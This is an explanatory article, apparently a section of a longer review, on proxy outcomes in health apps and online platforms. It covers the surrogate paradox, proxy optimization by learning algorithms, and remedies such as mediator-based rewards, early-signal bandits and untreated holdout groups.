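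Whether a proxy qualifies also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, app openings might be a fair basis for choosing between two wordings of a diary reminder, but not between a reminder and a tip that people can use without opening the app.

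### The surrogate paradox

If a proxy fails the criterion, a treatment can raise the proxy and still make the outcome worse, even when a higher proxy goes with a better outcome. This is called the *surrogate paradox*.

A hypothetical app for cutting down on alcohol has 100 users. Fifty open it only when prompted and never change their drinking. The other 50 open it with or without prompts. All of them would cut down if the app sent no prompts, but prompts discourage ten of them from trying. Prompting therefore raises the number of users who open the app from 50 to 100 but lowers the number who cut down from 50 to 40.

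| | People who open the app | People who cut down | Success rate among those who open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Prompts | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Prompting doubles app use but reduces successes by a fifth. Without prompts, everyone who opens the app succeeds and nobody else does, so app use and success are perfectly correlated. A team that relied on this correlation would expect prompting to add 50 successes.

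The example breaks Prentice's main condition, because the success rate among people who open the app is 100% without prompts and 40% with them. The size of the error follows from splitting the true effect into two sums:

$$\sum_s P(Y{=}1\mid s,0)\,\big[P(s\mid 1)-P(s\mid 0)\big]\;+\;\sum_s\big[P(Y{=}1\mid s,1)-P(Y{=}1\mid s,0)\big]\,P(s\mid 1).$$

Here $s$ is a value of the proxy, and the 0 or 1 after it is the value of $A$. The left-hand sum is the effect the proxy predicts, and the right-hand sum is zero when the criterion holds. In this example the sums are 0.5 and −0.6, for a total of −0.1, or ten fewer successes per 100 people.

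The paradox arises only if prompts affect both groups of users. If prompts only brought in the 50 people who never change, app use would double and successes would stay at 50. If prompts only put off the ten, successes would fall to 40, but app use would stay at 50, so there would be no apparent improvement.

An intervention can improve a proxy that causes the outcome and still make the outcome worse. Suppose the 50 motivated users cut down because of the app and would fail without it. Opening the app then causes success for half of all users, yet prompting still does harm. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that a positive average effect of the proxy on the outcome cannot rule out the paradox.

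*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together do rule it out:

1. With or without the treatment, people with a higher proxy tend to have a better outcome.
2. For every level of the proxy, the treatment makes people at least as likely to exceed it.
3. Among people with the same proxy, those who got the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

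The alcohol app fails the third condition. The second condition requires more than a higher average. If messages led active people to walk 2,000 more steps a day and an equal number of inactive people to walk 1,000 fewer, the average would rise by 500. Overall health could still get worse if the lost steps harmed the inactive people more than the extra steps helped the active people.

To check the third condition, a team has to measure the outcome both with and without prompts, which directly shows whether those prompts help. The proxy becomes useful later for judging new prompts, as long as they work in the same way as the old ones.

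### How often the direction is wrong

Reversals seem to be uncommon on online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom did not see reversals as a common concern. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. At that rate, a platform running 10,000 experiments a year would still make about 500 decisions that the longer data would change.

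In one exception, Facebook limited notifications to the most relevant ones. The time people spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. A team that judged the change by its early effect would have gone back to sending more notifications.

This record is only mildly reassuring for health apps. The platforms mostly compare engagement now with engagement later, so the proxy and the goal are nearly the same thing. App openings and drinking are much less alike. The record of long experiments is also incomplete, because teams tend to stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad.

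### What optimization adds

So far the treatment has stayed fixed. A learning algorithm keeps changing it, and always toward whatever raises the proxy. Consider an invented app that sends one food notification a day, at one of three moments:

| Moment | Extra app openings per 100 notifications | Extra low-salt choices per 100 notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at a grocery store | 20 | 10 |
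| Arriving at a restaurant | 20 | 8 |
| Sitting at home in the evening | 50 | 0 |

If the app picks the moment at random, 100 notifications produce an average of 30 extra openings and six extra low-salt choices. In a trial, the team would see both go up and might reasonably adopt openings as the reward. The algorithm would then send every notification in the evening, when people have time to look at their phones. Extra openings would rise from 30 to 50, and the extra low-salt choices would disappear.

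The trial's result was correct, but it applied to a mix of moments that the algorithm then stopped using. In Prentice's terms, the algorithm has created a new treatment for which nobody has validated the proxy, an example of Goodhart's law.

Designers can make the same mistake by hand. An expert in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a platform where engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days. If the team starts sending a notification every seven days, seven-day engagement goes up, but the habit that made it predictive may not get stronger.

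Meta (2022) describes a problem of this kind at Instagram, where a model chose which daily digests of stories to send by predicting whether the person would click. The click rate rose significantly, but many of the notifications went to active users who would have seen the stories anyway. The engineers then ran an experiment that dropped each eligible notification with 50% probability, and trained a new model to predict how much a notification changed the chance that someone would be active. Instagram could then send far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

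Health algorithms that randomize between sending a prompt and sending nothing can already estimate this difference, but it is still a difference in the proxy. In the alcohol example, prompts change app use only among the 50 people who never change their drinking, so an algorithm that prompted people based on the largest difference would send all its prompts to them. This would spare the ten people whom prompts put off, but app use would still double with no extra successes.

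### Four remedies

| Remedy | Main assumption | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Use several intermediate steps from a causal graph | The graph includes every important way a prompt affects the outcome | Simulations that use data from health trials |
| Combine early signals with the delayed outcome | Early signals mean the same for new options as for old ones | Real users of Spotify, for podcast recommendations |
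| Check the proxy against the long-term outcome | Later prompts work like the ones in the check | Real users of online platforms |
| Leave a group untreated | The team can measure the outcome equally well in both groups | Real users, in health trials and on online platforms |

### Rewards from a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses one for a planned version of HeartSteps, where the goal is to raise a daily survey score for commitment to being active. In this graph, a suggestion increases steps in the next 30 minutes, which strengthens commitment, but too many suggestions make people use the app less, which weakens it. Variables that link suggestions to commitment, such as steps and app use, are called *mediators*.

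The algorithm learns from the survey score itself, uses the mediators to track the person's situation, and plans beyond the current day. The team compared it with a bandit rewarded for 30-minute steps, using simulated people modeled on 42 HeartSteps users. The new algorithm did better on average in six of seven simulated settings, especially when the harmful path was strong. In the seventh, suggestions did so much more good than harm that the best policy was to send one nearly every time, and the bandit also learned this policy. A short-term proxy can work well enough when the delayed harm is small.

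Other designs include the mediators in the reward. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) replaces the observed reward with a prediction based partly on the short-term outcome and app engagement. Suppose a prompt adds 100 steps, which raises a wellbeing score by 0.05, but also irritates people into using the app less, which lowers the score by 0.08. A reward based on steps alone would be +0.05, while one that also includes app use would be the correct −0.03. But if the irritation lowers wellbeing without changing app use, neither mediator reflects the harm and the reward is wrong again.

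Predicting the score also removes noise. If the mediators explain 20% of the variation in the score, the predicted score has only a fifth of the variance, so an algorithm that knew the right weights would need roughly a fifth as much data. *Mediator-Based Reward Design in Online Contextual Bandit* shows that using the predicted score as the reward introduces no bias if the mediators capture every causal path from the action to the outcome. A slightly biased reward can still help over a short enough period, when reducing noise matters more than avoiding the bias.

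The weights are a weak point. In the alcohol example, data from people who got no prompts would give each app opening a weight of one success, because motivated people both open the app and cut down on drinking. An algorithm using that weight would estimate that prompting adds 50 successes when it actually reduces successes by ten. Gao and colleagues assume that researchers have measured all such common causes, but motivation is hard to measure. Learning the weights from randomized experiments is safer. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues describe, methods that relied on observational data were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

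ADAPT, the walking program with a weekly survey reward, adds a proxy in a way that barely changes the goal. Liu and colleagues define the reward for week $w$ as

$$R_{w+1}=b_{w+1}+\gamma e_{w+1}-e_w,$$

where $b$ is the estimated survey score, $e$ is an estimate of how useful the person finds the app, and $\gamma=0.9$ gives later weeks less weight. The usefulness terms nearly cancel over time, because each week's $+\gamma e$ returns a week later as $-e$ with a weight of $\gamma$. Over $W$ weeks they add up to

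$$\gamma^{W}e_W-e_0.$$

The algorithm can't change the starting value $e_0$, and after the planned 36 weeks $\gamma^{W}$ is only about 0.02. So if perceived usefulness is a poor proxy, it may slow the learning but will hardly change which policy is best. Nothing similar keeps the Oralytics penalty for burden from changing the best policy. A proxy can still influence ADAPT's algorithm in another way, because when someone skips the survey, the algorithm estimates $b$ partly from their steps.

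Liu and colleagues tested several designs on simulated people based on 28 participants in an earlier 12-week trial, ADAPT. With the usefulness terms alone, the algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time. The only version that beat random sending also divided each weekly score among that week's decisions, using mediators such as steps in the next four hours. Its gain was small with the effects estimated from the trial, and became clear only when the team made the simulated effect that passes through steps much stronger.

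In the planned ADAPT trial, about half of the 150 participants will be the algorithm's first real users. The trial compares people who have the whole ADAPT program with people who don't, so it can't isolate the reward's contribution.

### Learning before the outcome arrives

An algorithm can also keep the long-term outcome as its reward and use early signals only to predict it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues built such a system for Spotify (*Impatient Bandits*, 2025), which wants to recommend new podcasts that people will still be listening to two months later. Waiting 60 days for each result would be too slow, and the first day's clicks are a poor predictor of long-term listening.

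The system first learns from older podcasts how early listening relates to listening over 60 days. For a new podcast, it predicts the 60-day result from the data so far, estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and chooses recommendations by Thompson sampling. It updates the prediction with each further day of listening data.

In a simplified model where an early signal and the final outcome both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$, observing the signal reduces the outcome's standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\sigma$ is 10 days of listening, a first-week signal with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation only to 8.7 days, so the algorithm should keep exploring instead of committing to the podcast with the best first week. A one-month signal with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 4.4 days.

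Spotify tested the method in a large A/B test, found a significant benefit, and now uses it in its recommendation system. This is the best evidence from real users for any of the learning methods here, although the goal is still engagement.

The method would be harder to use in a health app. Spotify records listening automatically, but a health team may have to ask people about their drinking, and some won't answer. Zhang and colleagues also model each user as getting one recommendation. A health app might send 60 prompts before it can measure a 60-day outcome, and it would be hard to tell which prompts helped. The method would suit a choice the app makes once per person, such as whether to start with daily or weekly messages.

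If the true outcome is expensive to measure, the algorithm could measure it only some of the time. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) studies bandit algorithms that receive the surrogate first and can then acquire the true outcome. This work is theoretical so far.

### Checking the proxy

Sigerson and colleagues' experts broadly agreed that validating a proxy requires at least some long experiments. A few are enough to test an existing proxy. To learn from experiments how to weight several measures, a team needs at least as many experiments as measures. Few health apps have run that many, which is a good reason to prefer one or two simple proxies. The team also has to repeat the check, because a relationship found in old notification experiments can stop holding as the notifications change.

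Comparing results across many small experiments can create a false link between proxy and outcome. If a treatment group happens to include more motivated people, both its app use and its health will look better, even if the treatment did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's participants in half, then estimating the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other.

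The most direct check for a health app would be to randomly assign people to the learning algorithm or a simple fixed rule for several months, then compare the groups on both the reward and the health outcome. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take groups almost as large as PEARL's.

Smaller trials can show much less. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses data from the first HeartSteps trial to study how suggestions in the first five weeks affected daily steps in the sixth, both through a mediator and in other ways. But the trial was too small to measure even the total effect on those steps, so splitting that effect into parts is unlikely to show whether a proxy is sound.

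### Keeping an untreated group

Comparing an algorithm with a simpler rule shows which is better, but both could be worse than no intervention. To find out, a team needs a *holdout*, a random group that does not get the intervention. PEARL's control group served as a holdout for two months, and the main Drink Less trial compared the app with a webpage for six months.

A company could keep a holdout group that doesn't receive the intervention after launch. With 20,000 users and a 5% holdout, it could compare 1,000 untreated people with 19,000 treated ones and have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. PEARL increased steps by about 0.1 standard deviations over its control group, so with a much smaller holdout, the company would probably miss an effect of that size.

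The team needs an outcome it can measure in both groups, such as blood pressure or survey answers. App use won't work if the holdout group has no app. People in the holdout group may also stop answering surveys sooner, or find another app. If the company keeps updating its algorithm, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the versions, so the benefits of an early version could hide harm from a later one.

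The result can depend on how long the holdout lasts. Facebook turned off some of its content quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens. After two years, they were less active than other users. A health company that replaces its holdout every six months, so that nobody goes without a useful program for long, could miss an effect that takes two years to appear.
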